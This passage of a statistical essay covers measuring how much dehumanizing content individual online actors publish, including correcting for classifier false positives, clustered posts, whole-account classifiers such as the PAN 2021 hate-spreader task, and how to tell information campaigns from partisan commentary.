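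The standard errors above assume that the team knows t and f exactly, but it has to estimate them from posts that people have labeled by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty. With a harmless and b dehumanizing posts in the labeled set, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is roughly

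[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/a + p² t(1 − t)/b] / (t − f)²

If the team labeled 200 harmless and 100 dehumanizing posts, the commentator's standard error rises from 0.02 to about 0.035 and the campaigner's from 0.04 to 0.05. Scoring more of the commentator's posts barely helps, because even with an unlimited number the standard error would be nearly 0.03. For actors with a low share, almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from f, so labeling more harmless posts helps most.

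Researchers often have far fewer labels than scores. *Networked Hatred*, a conference abstract by Elizaveta Chernenko, describes a study of Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels around the 2022 invasion that measures each channel by its share of dehumanizing posts. Language models classified 238,190 posts, and people labeled 225. If a fifth of those 225 were dehumanizing, a measured recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the margin would be wider for each country separately.

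### The terrorism reporter

The correction assumes that the classifier has the same error rates for every actor, and it fails when they differ. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a reporter covers terrorism and migration, and that 2% of the reporter's posts are dehumanizing, as with the commentator. The posts often describe violence, name minorities and quote extremists, so the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. It flags about 83 of 400 posts, and the formula, which still uses a false positive rate of 5%, gives an estimate that 29% are dehumanizing.

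| Invented actor | True share | Real false-positive rate | Flags in 400 posts | Estimated share, assuming 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator | 0.02 | 0.05 | about 24 | 0.02 |
| Campaigner | 0.30 | 0.05 | about 86 | 0.30 |
| Reporter | 0.02 | 0.20 | about 83 | 0.29 |
| Group that quotes hate to rebut it | 0 | 0.16 | about 62 | 0.19 |

More data makes this problem worse because it reduces only random error. With 40,000 posts, the estimate for the reporter would still be 0.29, but its standard error would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, so the platform would be almost certain of a wrong estimate.

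A false-positive rate of 0.20 is plausible. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services on four public datasets during 2024. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless texts in one dataset and 41.1% in another. Perspective's rates ranged from 1.2% to 42.3%. Some of this variation arises because the datasets define hate differently, but an actor whose posts resemble the second dataset would also have many harmless posts flagged. The services also tended to flag counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

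Newer models still do some of this. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that the group has reclaimed, and the gap mostly vanished when sentences were identical except for the group named. So the wording affected GLM's errors more than the group's name did, and people who often write this way would still be wrongly flagged more often. Another model, MiniMax, misjudged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. The last row of the table applies that rate to a group that posts nothing else.

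A classifier can also react to words that seem unrelated to hate. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word "you" (or a form of it) and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. For a single human rater, the rates were 6% and 10%. Replies address people more often than opening comments do, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of a thread, while the human labels showed a slight fall. The standard correction raised the false trend to 2.02 points, because it divides by t − f and so enlarges any error that follows a pattern. Toxicity is a broader label than dehumanization, but for the same reason an account that often argues with people could well get a higher score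 than a page that only broadcasts.

The same thing can happen when a team compares two actors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes using language models to grade other models' exam answers. On biology questions, one grader's t − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting t − f separately for everything compared, along with the difference and its uncertainty. For actors, this means checking whether the classifier is equally good on the reporter's posts and the campaigner's before ranking them.

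A platform might prefer to use precision, which its reviewers already measure. It could assume that a flagged post has the same chance of being dehumanizing whoever wrote it, assume the same for unflagged posts, and add up the chances. But this pulls every actor's estimate toward the platform's average. If 5% of all posts in the example were dehumanizing, about 39% of flagged posts and 2% of unflagged posts would be dehumanizing, and the campaigner's estimate would be 10% instead of 30%. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated two assumptions with a weak classifier: that a score keeps its meaning, as here, and that error rates stay fixed. When error rates were fixed, assuming that scores kept their meaning gave an estimate of 24% when the truth was 60%. When scores kept their meaning, assuming fixed error rates gave 98% when the truth was 33%. With a strong classifier,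 the wrong assumption gave estimates within about eight percentage points of the truth. Neither assumption holds for the reporter, because both the error rates and the meaning of a score change with the topic.

### Measuring errors on the same beat

One remedy is to measure t and f separately for each topic and target group. With the correct false-positive rate, the reporter's estimate becomes (0.208 − 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.02. If an actor writes about several topics, the team can correct the estimate for each topic and average the results, weighted by the share of the actor's posts on each.

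Measuring the reporter's false-positive rate takes a lot of labeling. If the team used 50 harmless posts about terrorism and migration, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.15. With 400, it would still be about 0.07, so the team couldn't rule out that one post in seven was dehumanizing.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, used a classifier to compare how often sentences in party manifestos and news articles appeal to values such as security or concern for others. For concern for others, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences and 2.8% of news sentences. The true share of sentences appealing to this value differed by 10.2 points between the two kinds of text, but the standard correction for classifier error gave a difference of 30.4 points. Across all 19 values, corrections of this type inflated differences by a factor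 of 2.6 to 3.9. Using separate error rates for manifestos and news removed the inflation on average, but those rates were so noisy that the method detected none of the nine differences that were statistically significant in the expert labels.

Labeling some documents from each group and using them to correct that group's estimate directly worked better. Across nine languages, with about 58 labeled documents per language, this detected 86% of the clear differences, compared with 49% for plain counts. With about 22 documents, it detected 60%, compared with 51% for plain counts, and with six it did worse than plain counts. These documents had nearly 30 sentences each, so labeling 22 short posts would not give the same improvement.

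For a single actor, people can similarly label a sample of that actor's posts. If reviewers label 100 randomly chosen posts by the reporter, they should find about two dehumanizing ones, with a standard error of about 0.014 for the estimated share. This is five times as precise as the estimate that needed 400 labels to estimate the false-positive rate, and the classifier's weakness on posts about terrorism no longer affects the result. For the campaigner, 100 labels give a standard error of about 0.046. Taking the flagged share of all 400 posts minus that of the 100 labeled posts, and adding a fraction of this difference to the estimate, would lower the standard error to about 0.039. The classifier therefore adds little precision once people have read a decent sample. Its main use is to suggest whose posts to read, and how well it does this depends on how many false alarms it raises across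 the platform.

Human annotators can share an error too. Those who find all coverage of terrorism hostile will make the same mistake on every post by a reporter who covers it. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing in posts by other actors, hiding the names, and using several annotators with different politics, though the annotators will probably still disagree often about implicit dehumanization.

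Comparing an actor with others who cover the same beat is easier because it doesn't require knowing the exact false-positive rate. If reporters on terrorism and migration typically get about 80 flags per 400 posts, the reporter's 83 are unremarkable. A campaigner on that beat, with a true share of 0.30, would get about 128. The difference of 45 flags is more than three times its standard error. But the comparison fails if most people who write about a topic are hostile, because a campaigner would then look normal. It also fails if the actors differ in another way that affects the classifier. Among 74 pairs of news sites that human labels could clearly rank by toxicity, Haiku reversed the order of 16.

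Changing the classifier's instructions sometimes helps. *Explain the Flag* (2026) found that its detection system flagged quotations, particularly in news headlines, and telling the system not to do so seemed to solve the problem. But in Yue and Vance's study, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic made the false trend larger. An instruction to ignore quotations would also exempt some of the five anti-Muslim publishers' most effective baits, which were quotations from Muslims.

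### Twenty posts about one story

The standard errors so far treat the 400 posts as independent, but posts come in bunches. After an attack, a page may post about it 20 times in a week with the same names and phrases, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of these posts will probably wrongly flag several others.

The usual adjustment divides the number of posts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of posts per story and r is the correlation between posts on the same story. Suppose the campaigner's 400 posts are 20 posts on each of 20 stories, and r is 0.3. The divisor is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 400 posts carry about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the standard error grows from about 0.04 to 0.10. Even 1,000 posts on each story would equal only about 67 independent posts, so a longer window with more stories helps much more than extra posts on the same ones.

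A team that doesn't know r can resample whole stories. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same approach for pairs of comments on scientific papers. It drew 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculated the flagged share, drew new values for recall and the false-positive rate to reflect the size of the labeled set, and applied the correction. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Yeste and Rosso resampled whole documents for the same reason. Resampling stories and redrawing the error rates accounts for both bunching and limited labels, but it still assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same everywhere, so it would give the terrorism reporter an interval around the wrong number.

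If a team only wants to know what share of one fixed archive is dehumanizing, scoring every post removes sampling error. The classifier's errors remain, so the usual reduction in standard error for sampling a large part of a small collection has to be adjusted. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) derives the adjusted version for samples from populations of 100 to 1,000. In the example without bunching, scoring the campaigner's entire archive of 400 posts gives a standard error of about 0.03 instead of 0.04.

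### Actors with few posts

An account with 20 posts, six of them flagged, gets an estimate of (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.45, which is higher than the campaigner's but has a standard error of 0.19. On a platform with millions of small accounts, a ranking by raw estimates would put mostly accounts like this at the top, because small samples produce extreme results.

Shrinkage deals with this by moving each estimate toward the average for comparable actors, with uncertain estimates moving further. The weight on the actor's own estimate is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of true shares among comparable actors and e is the standard error of the actor's estimate. Suppose the average share is 0.03 and s is 0.10. The small account's weight is then 0.22, and its estimate falls from 0.45 to about 0.13. The campaigner's weight is 0.88, and the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.27. This formula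 works best when true shares follow a bell curve. Actual shares are probably close to zero for most actors and high for a few, and a model built for that pattern would lower the campaigner's estimate less.

Choosing which actors to treat as comparable is a moral decision as well as a statistical one. If a platform shrinks a new account's score toward the average for accounts with similar followers, the account starts with a reputation it did not earn. *Hate begets Hate* (Mathew, Illendula and colleagues, 2019), a study of the very loosely moderated social network Gab, is an extreme example. It gave high starting scores to accounts that had used words from a list of slurs in at least two posts, then spread the scores through follows and reposts, so even an account that posted nothing got a score based on its neighbors. This method is defensible for studying a network as a whole, and it finds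 people who spread hate through images or links, but it would be a poor basis for penalizing anyone.

### Share, count and reach

The number of dehumanizing posts an actor publishes is closer to a measure of the damage it does than their share of its output, which only describes what that output is like. Suppose a newspaper publishes 36,000 posts a year, of which 1% are dehumanizing. That is 360 posts, three times the campaigner's 120. On Gab, the accounts that Mathew and colleagues classed as hateful posted 4.32 times as much per month as the others, so shares alone would understate how much of what people saw came from those accounts.

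Counts are much more sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate, though. If the newspaper's real rate is 0.06 and the team uses 0.05, the estimated share is 1.8 percentage points too high, which adds about 650 posts to the dehumanizing count by mistake. Errors like this would push big publishers up a ranking by count. It seems sensible to use the share to judge whether an actor is unusual, and the count to judge how urgent the case is.

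Weighting each post by its views gets closer to the aggregate harm formula but makes the estimate less stable. If one of an actor's 400 posts gets a million views and the others get 1,000 each, the weighted share has the precision of about two posts, and a wrong flag on the most-viewed post could determine the result. People should therefore check the most-viewed posts by hand. Yue and Vance's general rule is to choose posts for labeling with a probability proportional to their weight in the final figure times the uncertainty about their label. The team then has to divide each labeled post's contribution by its chance of selection, because otherwise popular posts would count twice.

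### Changes over time

A platform may want to know whether an actor is getting worse. With 400 posts in each of two periods, the standard error of the difference for the campaigner is about 0.05, so a change of less than 10 points could easily be chance. Bunched posts make a real change even harder to detect. A team that tests an actor every month at the usual 5% level has a nearly 50% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

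When an actor changes subject, the estimate can wrongly suggest a change of attitude. Suppose that 10% of a commentator's posts are normally about terrorism, where the classifier's false-positive rate is 20%, and that their share rises to 50% after an attack. The overall false-positive rate goes from 0.065 to 0.125, and the estimated share of dehumanizing posts rises by about 11 points, although the commentator writes about each subject exactly as before. Calculating the change within each topic avoids this. Comparing the actor with others who cover the same subjects also helps, since the attack will have affected their posts too.

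Changes to the classifier cause the same confusion, so a team should rescore old posts whenever it updates the model. It should also label some new posts regularly. Wu and Resnick used labeled comments from August 2021 to estimate the share of toxic comments on news topics for each week of 2022. The averages were 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit. These estimates are reliable only if the labels were still a good guide up to 16 months later, and a war that began after the labeling dominated the news in 2022.

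Mathew and colleagues looked for persistence rather than single jumps. They scored each Gab account monthly as low, medium or high, and called it hateful only if at least 75% of its months were high. An account also needed at least five posts and six months of history. Two human judges, with a third to settle disagreements, agreed with 73% of the hateful labels and 67% of the non-hateful ones, so the rule was wrong quite often. A persistence rule avoids labelling people hateful for losing their temper for a few weeks after an attack, but a new campaign could run for months before the rule flagged it.

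## How well whole-account classifiers have worked

A platform can also train a classifier on whole accounts instead of scoring single posts. People label each account as hateful or not, and the model learns to predict the label from the account's posts and sometimes its connections. The published tests all concern openly hateful accounts, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a classifier would work on a page that publishes only accurate crime stories.

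### A competition to find spreaders

The most direct test is a 2021 competition at PAN, a series of contests on identifying and profiling authors from their writing. *Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter Task at PAN 2021* (Rangel, De La Peña Sarracén and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 300 English and 300 Spanish Twitter accounts, with 200 tweets from each. Half of the accounts in each language were "hate speech spreaders". The 66 teams trained their systems on 200 accounts per language, and the organizers tested the systems on the other 100.

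The winning team averaged 79% accuracy, with 73% in English and 85% in Spanish. Guessing would get 50%. The best English result was 75%, from a team that didn't enter the Spanish half. A simple baseline averaged 76% by counting strings of two to six characters and using logistic regression, which learns a weight for each string. Of the 61 teams that entered both languages, seven beat this baseline and one tied with it. The winner classified six more of the 200 accounts correctly than the baseline did.

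With only 100 test accounts per language, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the best of 66 entries probably owed part of its score to luck. *Unified and Multilingual Author Profiling for Detecting Haters* (Schlicht and de Paula, 2021) reports that one entry was right 67% of the time on English accounts held back from the training data and 58% on the official test.

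The systems wrongly flagged harmless accounts more often than they missed spreaders. Pooling all the teams' answers, Rangel and colleagues found that the systems flagged 39% of the harmless English accounts and missed 34% of the spreaders. In Spanish, they flagged 28% of the harmless accounts and missed 17% of the spreaders. The organizers concluded that software can find spreaders "with high precision", but warned that mistakes could have ethical or legal consequences.

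### What the label meant

The organizers looked for candidates by searching for hateful words, mainly about women or immigrants, and by going through the followers and contacts of known haters. They then read the candidates' timelines and labeled an account a spreader if it had more than ten hateful tweets.

If those tweets were among the 200 in the dataset, an account with 11 hateful tweets and 189 harmless ones would get the same spreader label as an account with 150 hateful tweets. The rule does separate clear cases, since the commentator in the earlier example, with a true share of 2%, would have about four hateful tweets in 200, and the campaigner would have about 60. But an account that writes one hateful tweet in 20 would exceed the limit about two times in five, depending on which 200 tweets the organizers collected.

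The other half of the dataset probably made the test easier. According to PAN's official task page, *Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter 2021* (2021), those accounts belonged to people who, as far as the organizers knew, had never shared hate speech. If so, the dataset leaves out people with two or three hateful tweets, who are common on a real platform and hard to classify.

Searching the contacts of known haters also finds people who discuss the same topics in the same slang, so a classifier can do well by learning those topics. The organizers masked links, hashtags and user names to limit this, but the baseline's success with short strings of letters suggests that vocabulary and topic accounted for much of the result. Schlicht and de Paula built their system to show which tweets and words it relied on, because a moderator who bans someone needs a reason. In their English example,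 the system focused on "feminism" in a fairly mild tweet.

The page of crime headlines would count as harmless under these rules, so a system would have to label it harmless to get a perfect score in this competition.

### One million accounts

Half of the accounts in the competition were spreaders, but the share on a real platform is much smaller. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's one million accounts belong to campaigners.

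| Campaigners the system catches | Harmless accounts it passes | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 750 | 249,750 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

A classifier in the top row performs roughly as well as the better systems at PAN, and it would flag a quarter of the platform's accounts. The middle row is far better than any system in the competition, but 11 of every 12 flags would be wrong. If reviewers read 100 posts from each flagged account at half a minute per post, checking the middle row's flags would take about 9,000 hours. Even in the bottom row, a platform that penalized every flagged account would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

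PAN's test had 50 harmless accounts per language, too few to show that a system belongs in the bottom row. A system that made no mistakes on those 50 could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would have to run the system on about 3,000 harmless accounts without a mistake.

Checking only the accounts that post regularly about a certain minority raises the base rate of campaigners. Suppose 20,000 of the million accounts do, and 500 of the campaigners are among them. A system with the middle row's error rates would flag 450 campaigners and 195 others, for a precision of 70%. Those error rates probably wouldn't hold, though, because the pool would contain many accounts like the terrorism reporter's. If the false-positive rate were 5%, precision would fall to 32%.

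A platform can also accept only flags that the post-level classifier scores as nearly certain. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) used this approach to choose participants for an experiment on ethnic hate in Nigeria. Users qualified if, over 19 months, they had written, reposted or liked at least two posts that scored above 0.9 for hate and above 0.5 for targeting an ethnic group. The researchers checked 50 of these users by hand and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, but even 67% is far better than the results in the table's top two rows.

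That precision probably means missing nearly all implicit material, since a classifier is rarely almost certain about it. Two posts in 19 months is also a low threshold for calling someone a campaigner, and a rule based on a count is more likely to flag busy accounts by mistake. Suppose the classifier gives such a high score to one harmless post in 10,000. Someone who has written or liked 1,000 harmless posts would qualify by mistake about one time in 200, and someone with 10,000 about one time in four.

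### Judging accounts by their connections

A post can look harmless until one sees who wrote it. Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, describe a reply to a tweet that mentioned the Holocaust. The reply incited violence without using any hateful word, but its author's profile contained white-supremacist imagery. They therefore asked crowdworkers to judge whole profiles.

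They started with 100,386 accounts linked by retweets and collected up to 200 tweets from each. They marked the accounts that had used any of 23 terms, such as "white genocide", and then spread the marks along the retweet links for two steps, so an account got a higher value if it often retweeted marked ones. They then sampled accounts from across the range of values, so that the sample would include hateful people who avoided the 23 terms. Crowdworkers, three to five per profile, classed 544 of about 5,000 accounts as hateful.

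The hateful accounts used fewer words related to hate, anger and terrorism than the others, which is a problem for any search that starts from hateful words, as PAN's did. They used more swear words and more words about love. About 41% of their retweets were of other hateful accounts. This partly reflects the sampling, which favored accounts close to users of the 23 terms, but a classifier can use these retweet connections in addition to the text.

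Ribeiro and colleagues compared a model that read only an account's own tweets with one that also used information from neighboring accounts in the retweet network. Adding the network information raised the chance that the model scored a random hateful account above a random normal one from 88% to 95%. Other features of the account, such as how often it tweeted, made little difference. The network information also helped predict which accounts Twitter would suspend. That result doesn't depend on the crowdworkers' opinions, though Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons.

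The network model's F1 was only 67%, which, with its accuracy of 91%, implies a recall of about 85% and a false-positive rate of about 8%. On the platform with a million accounts, a model with those error rates would find 850 of the 1,000 campaigners and wrongly flag about 83,000 other accounts, so about 1% of its flags would be correct. Eight years of progress in language models should have greatly improved how such classifiers handle text. Two graph-based studies, *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media* (2021) and *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021), reused the same 544 hateful accounts, so the evidence on network features is narrower than it would be if each study had used its own data.

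Ribeiro and colleagues worried that a platform using a whole-account classifier could suspend people for their context rather than for anything they wrote. For example, a reporter who retweets extremists to expose them can have much the same network neighbors as an admirer. The researchers suggested using the classifier only to decide which accounts people should review.

### Recognizing authors instead of hate

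*Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues, used follower connections between authors to classify single tweets. The dataset had 16,202 tweets from 1,875 authors, each tweet labeled racist, sexist or neither. A program turned each author's position in the follower graph into 200 numbers. Adding these numbers as input to a classifier based on character strings raised its F1 from 83.8% to 87.6% overall, and from 72% to 82% for sexist tweets. A classifier that used only the numbers had an F1 of 71% for sexist tweets, nearly matching the one that used only the text.

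This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers split the data by tweet, so the same person's tweets could appear in both the training and test sets. A model could do well by learning that a particular person writes sexist tweets. The problem is most obvious for the racist tweets, all of which came from five people.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, measured how much this matters for the same collection of tweets. Two users had written 65% of the hateful ones, and a program that did nothing but recognize those two users would get an F1 of 87%.

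They then reran two published systems with reported scores of 93% and 94%. Fixing other mistakes in the original experiments, which had let test data influence the training, lowered the scores to 73% and 80%. When the researchers also kept any author from appearing in both the training and the test set, the scores fell to 44% and 35%, and the systems found only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets.

Training on tweets from more authors improved the results. Arango and colleagues capped each user at 250 tweets per category and added hateful tweets from another collection. The new training set had half as many tweets as the old one, but the systems scored 78% and 76% on authors who were not in the training data. On a third collection, their F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 53% and 62%.

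Author history has also helped classifiers mostly with authors they had already seen in training. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, gave a classifier the average of an author's latest 20 tweets along with the tweet to judge. When they divided the data by tweet, so that the same author could appear in both training and test data, the history raised the F1 for sexism from 70.7% to 81.9%. When they divided it by author, the F1 rose only from 37.8% to 40.8%. On another collection, the history made almost no difference with either division.

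A platform can reasonably take past offenses into account, but a list is enough for that. It needs a classifier for people who aren't on the list, so the test has to use authors who aren't in the training data. If one person runs five pages, all five must go in the same set, either training or test. Outside researchers often can't check whether the two sets share authors. When Arango and colleagues asked the organizers of the third collection which tweets shared an author, the organizers refused, partly on privacy grounds.

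PAN's competition split its data by account, so no system was tested on an account it had been trained on. Training on a test account's friends could still have raised scores, since the organizers found some of the spreaders through the same networks.

### Giving a language model the whole feed

A team starting today would probably give a language model the whole feed and ask it about the account directly. At about 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per tweet, 200 tweets come to 6,000 tokens, well within the capacity of current models.

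Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from existing collections, numbered them, and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They repeated each setting 128 times with different sentences. As the inputs grew longer, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. They also missed implicitly harmful sentences more often than explicitly harmful ones, and generally did best on harmful sentences near the beginning of the input. Two of the models accepted inputs of up to 30,000 tokens, and the proportion of harmful sentences seemed to have much the same effect at that length.

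The models estimated the share of harmful sentences more accurately when they saw many sentences together. When Llama 3 judged sentences one at a time, it called 71% of them hateful in a collection where the true share was 38%. When it saw many at once, it flagged close to the true share, though it often picked the wrong sentences.

An actor-level score depends on the share of the actor's posts that are hateful, so missed posts and false flags can cancel out. Suppose 20 of an actor's 100 posts are hateful, and a model misses eight of them and wrongly flags eight others. Two in five of its flags are wrong, but it still flags 20 posts, so it correctly estimates the share at 20%.

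It's not clear that this would hold for real accounts. Ghorbanpour and Fraser mainly tested inputs in which 5% to 50% of the sentences were harmful, whereas most accounts on a platform post almost nothing harmful. They suggest that a long list helps a model estimate how many sentences are likely to be harmful, but not identify which ones. A model that overestimates this number may well flag posts in a harmless feed. The correction formula for known errors could fix this only if the team measured recall and the false-positive rate on feeds of similar length and with a similar share of hateful posts, because both factors affect these rates. A platform also needs to know which posts were hateful if the actor appeals.

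Post order is easier to deal with. If a model gives more weight to the beginning of a feed, an account's score could depend on whether its newest or oldest posts come first. A team can run the model several times with the posts shuffled and average the results, or give it the posts in smaller batches.

The main advantage of classifying a whole feed is that the model processes three hundred headlines together and could detect that nearly every offender in them belongs to the same minority. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's experiment doesn't test this, since their sentences were unrelated and each harmful one was harmful by itself. Nobody seems to have published a test yet, even with the much stronger models of 2026. I guess that those models can describe the pattern quite easily when asked, and that the harder part will be keeping them from wrongly finding it in a local newspaper.

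Such a test should also hide the publishers' names. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) reports that adding the author's name and username to a post generally helped older language models to detect antisemitism. The researchers expected this, because the speaker's identity helps distinguish posts that make an antisemitic remark from posts that describe or criticize one. Names are useful when the speaker is well known, but a model that recognizes the name Jihad Watch may simply repeat what its training data contained about the site. It would then look as accurate as a model that classified the site by its headlines, but it could not do the same for an unknown page with similar headlines.

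### Shares instead of labels

Chernenko's study of Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels measures each channel by its share of dehumanizing posts, which avoids an arbitrary limit such as PAN's ten tweets. It covers December 24, 2021 to April 24, 2022, starting two months before the full-scale invasion, and allows for the share to change over time.

One of the study's two statistical models relates a post's views, reactions and forwards to whether it is dehumanizing. The other tracks which channels forward one another's posts, to test whether a channel's share of dehumanizing posts changes in response to its connections, or the reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier used the fact that hateful accounts cluster together, but it couldn't show whether they seek each other out or make each other more hateful.

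Chernenko wrote the abstract before the full estimation was finished. The preliminary results suggest that dehumanizing language became more central in both countries' networks, earlier in Russia than in Ukraine, and that audiences responded to it more over time. Its use looked more strategic and top-down in Russian state-affiliated channels and more reactive in Ukrainian ones. These comparisons depend on the language models making similar errors on both countries' posts.

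## Telling an information campaign from commentary and partisan talk

An account's share of dehumanizing posts doesn't show why the account publishes them. Suppose a platform checks four accounts that often write about the Tarvians, the invented minority from the earlier example, and its classifier flags 80 of each account's last 400 posts.

One account belongs to a campaigner who wants readers to see Tarvians as a menace and picks stories for that purpose. A second belongs to a reporter in a town where one of the criminal gangs is Tarvian. A third belongs to a partisan who argues about immigration most evenings and supports a party that wants less of it. The fourth belongs to a Tarvian woman who reposts the abuse people send her so that others can see it.

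Anyone who reads a sample of the posts can clear the woman within minutes and the reporter fairly soon, because most of those flags are the classifier's mistakes. Telling the campaigner from the partisan is harder, since both may really have written 80 hostile posts. An information campaign is a sustained, purposeful effort to fix a certain picture of a group or issue in an audience. The partisan also posts steadily and with a purpose, to win votes for a policy. A partisan who tries to win them by frightening people about Tarvians is running a campaign too, even if sincere. For some accounts, there may be no correct answer about which side of the line they fall on.

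Several signs make a campaign more likely, but other people can show each of them.

| Sign | Someone else who might show it |
|---|---|
| Nearly all posts concern one group | Abuse survivors who track cases against one church's priests |
| No mention of acquittals or other counterexamples | A small newspaper without a court reporter |
| Claims about a whole group, drawn from individual cases | An angry relative of a crime victim |
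| Many accounts post the same thing within minutes | A trade union or a charity appeal |
| False names or locations | A dissident, or someone hiding from a stalker |
| Undisclosed funding | A town page that a local business quietly supports |

### The stories an account leaves out

The abuse survivors' site might publish only true, damning stories about priests from one church. Judged only by its range of subjects, it would look as bad as the page of crime headlines. But its stories concern people who hold an office and an institution that may have protected them. That distinction would no longer hold if the site began to report shoplifting by ordinary members of the church.

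An account's treatment of counterexamples can help distinguish a campaign from ordinary commentary. Suppose a page reported the arrests of 12 Tarvians who were later acquitted, and mentioned none of the acquittals. If local newspapers report half of the acquittals in cases they have covered, an ordinary paper would miss all 12 about one time in 4,000. If they report only one in ten, it would miss all 12 about 28% of the time. The test is therefore of little use until someone has measured how often ordinary papers report acquittals. An AI agent could now collect the outcomes of cases covered by the page and by the papers, at least in countries that publish their court records.

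A token counterexample is weak evidence that a writer is offering commentary rather than taking part in a campaign. *Measures to Prohibit Slogans that Incite Hatred* (2026), the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network's submission to a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales, quotes passages about Muslims from four large Australian news outlets and describes them as "a pattern of messaging". One columnist writes that most Muslims in Australia want only peace and that two nurses in an antisemitic incident don't represent them, then attacks Muslim organizations for not saying so themselves. The network classes this as collective blame, which is a reasonable reading because the columnist expects the organizations to answer for two strangers. But a program that counted counterexamples would have scored the column in the columnist's favor.

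The submission collects hostile passages from several writers at several outlets, but it can't show how common such passages are in everything those outlets published about Muslims. Collecting the worst examples would make almost any large newspaper appear to be running a campaign.

Current language models can easily tell a claim about individuals, such as "two Tarvians stole a minibus", from a generalization about their group, such as "Tarvians steal". But a careful campaigner leaves readers to make the generalization themselves, while a partisan may state it outright in anger. A platform that relied on explicit generalizations to detect campaigns would mostly catch partisans.

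### Purpose and deniability

A dog whistle is a message that sounds harmless to most people but has a hostile meaning for some. Young (2025), in *Dogwhistles, Discrimination, Humour and the Law*, explains that speakers use them partly because they can deny the hostile meaning afterwards, which is easier if they can say they were joking. This is awkward for courts, which look for an intention to promote hatred when they apply international law on incitement to hatred.

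Young uses the philosopher Jennifer Saul's distinction between two kinds of dog whistle. Some are codes that only sympathizers understand. Others influence people who would reject open racism and don't notice the appeal. In the United States, "welfare queen" did this by suggesting lazy Black women without mentioning race. Hostile comments under a post may reveal a code, since sympathizers tend to reply with similar hostility, but they are much less likely to reveal an appeal that readers don't notice.

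Decoding a dog whistle usually requires knowing who is speaking, and this can easily become a judgment of the speaker's party. Young suggests that some people would hear the slogan "I want my country back", from the 2024 British election campaign, as a call to make Britain white again. This reading relies on the speaker having been a white, right-wing member of parliament who had recently joined an anti-immigration party. It may be right, but the slogan also echoes an earlier one about sovereignty and the European Union, and many people who repeat it may mean only that.

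The best evidence of purpose is often something the author didn't write for the public. Young describes a style guide, reported on by HuffPost in 2017, for writers at the white supremacist website *Daily Stormer*. According to the guide, humor draws readers in, and they are then "slowly awakened to reality by repeatedly reading the same points". Because this is in the publisher's own words, it is stronger evidence of a plan to change opinions through repetition than any count of posts could be.

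A court can order a publisher to hand over such documents. A platform can't, but it does know who administers a page, who pays for its advertisements and whether the page earns money from advertising. Earnings are ambiguous evidence, though, because an owner may publish frightening stories about Tarvians only to attract clicks, without having any opinion of Tarvians. Readers get the same stories either way, so a commercial motive affects how we describe the owner much more than it affects the harm.

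### A scale from partisan to terrorist

Risius, Blasiak and colleagues (2021) tried to replace the usual choice between "terrorist" and "not terrorist" with four levels, each with typical beliefs, behavior and group dynamics. They wrote *Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET)* for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist material. Their classification of examples is tentative.

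| Level | Typical behavior | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: partisan | Populism, satire, dog-whistling, peaceful campaigning | Scottish National Party, One Nation |
| 1: fringe | Denigrating an opposing group, blaming outsiders, censoring dissent | Westboro Baptist Church |
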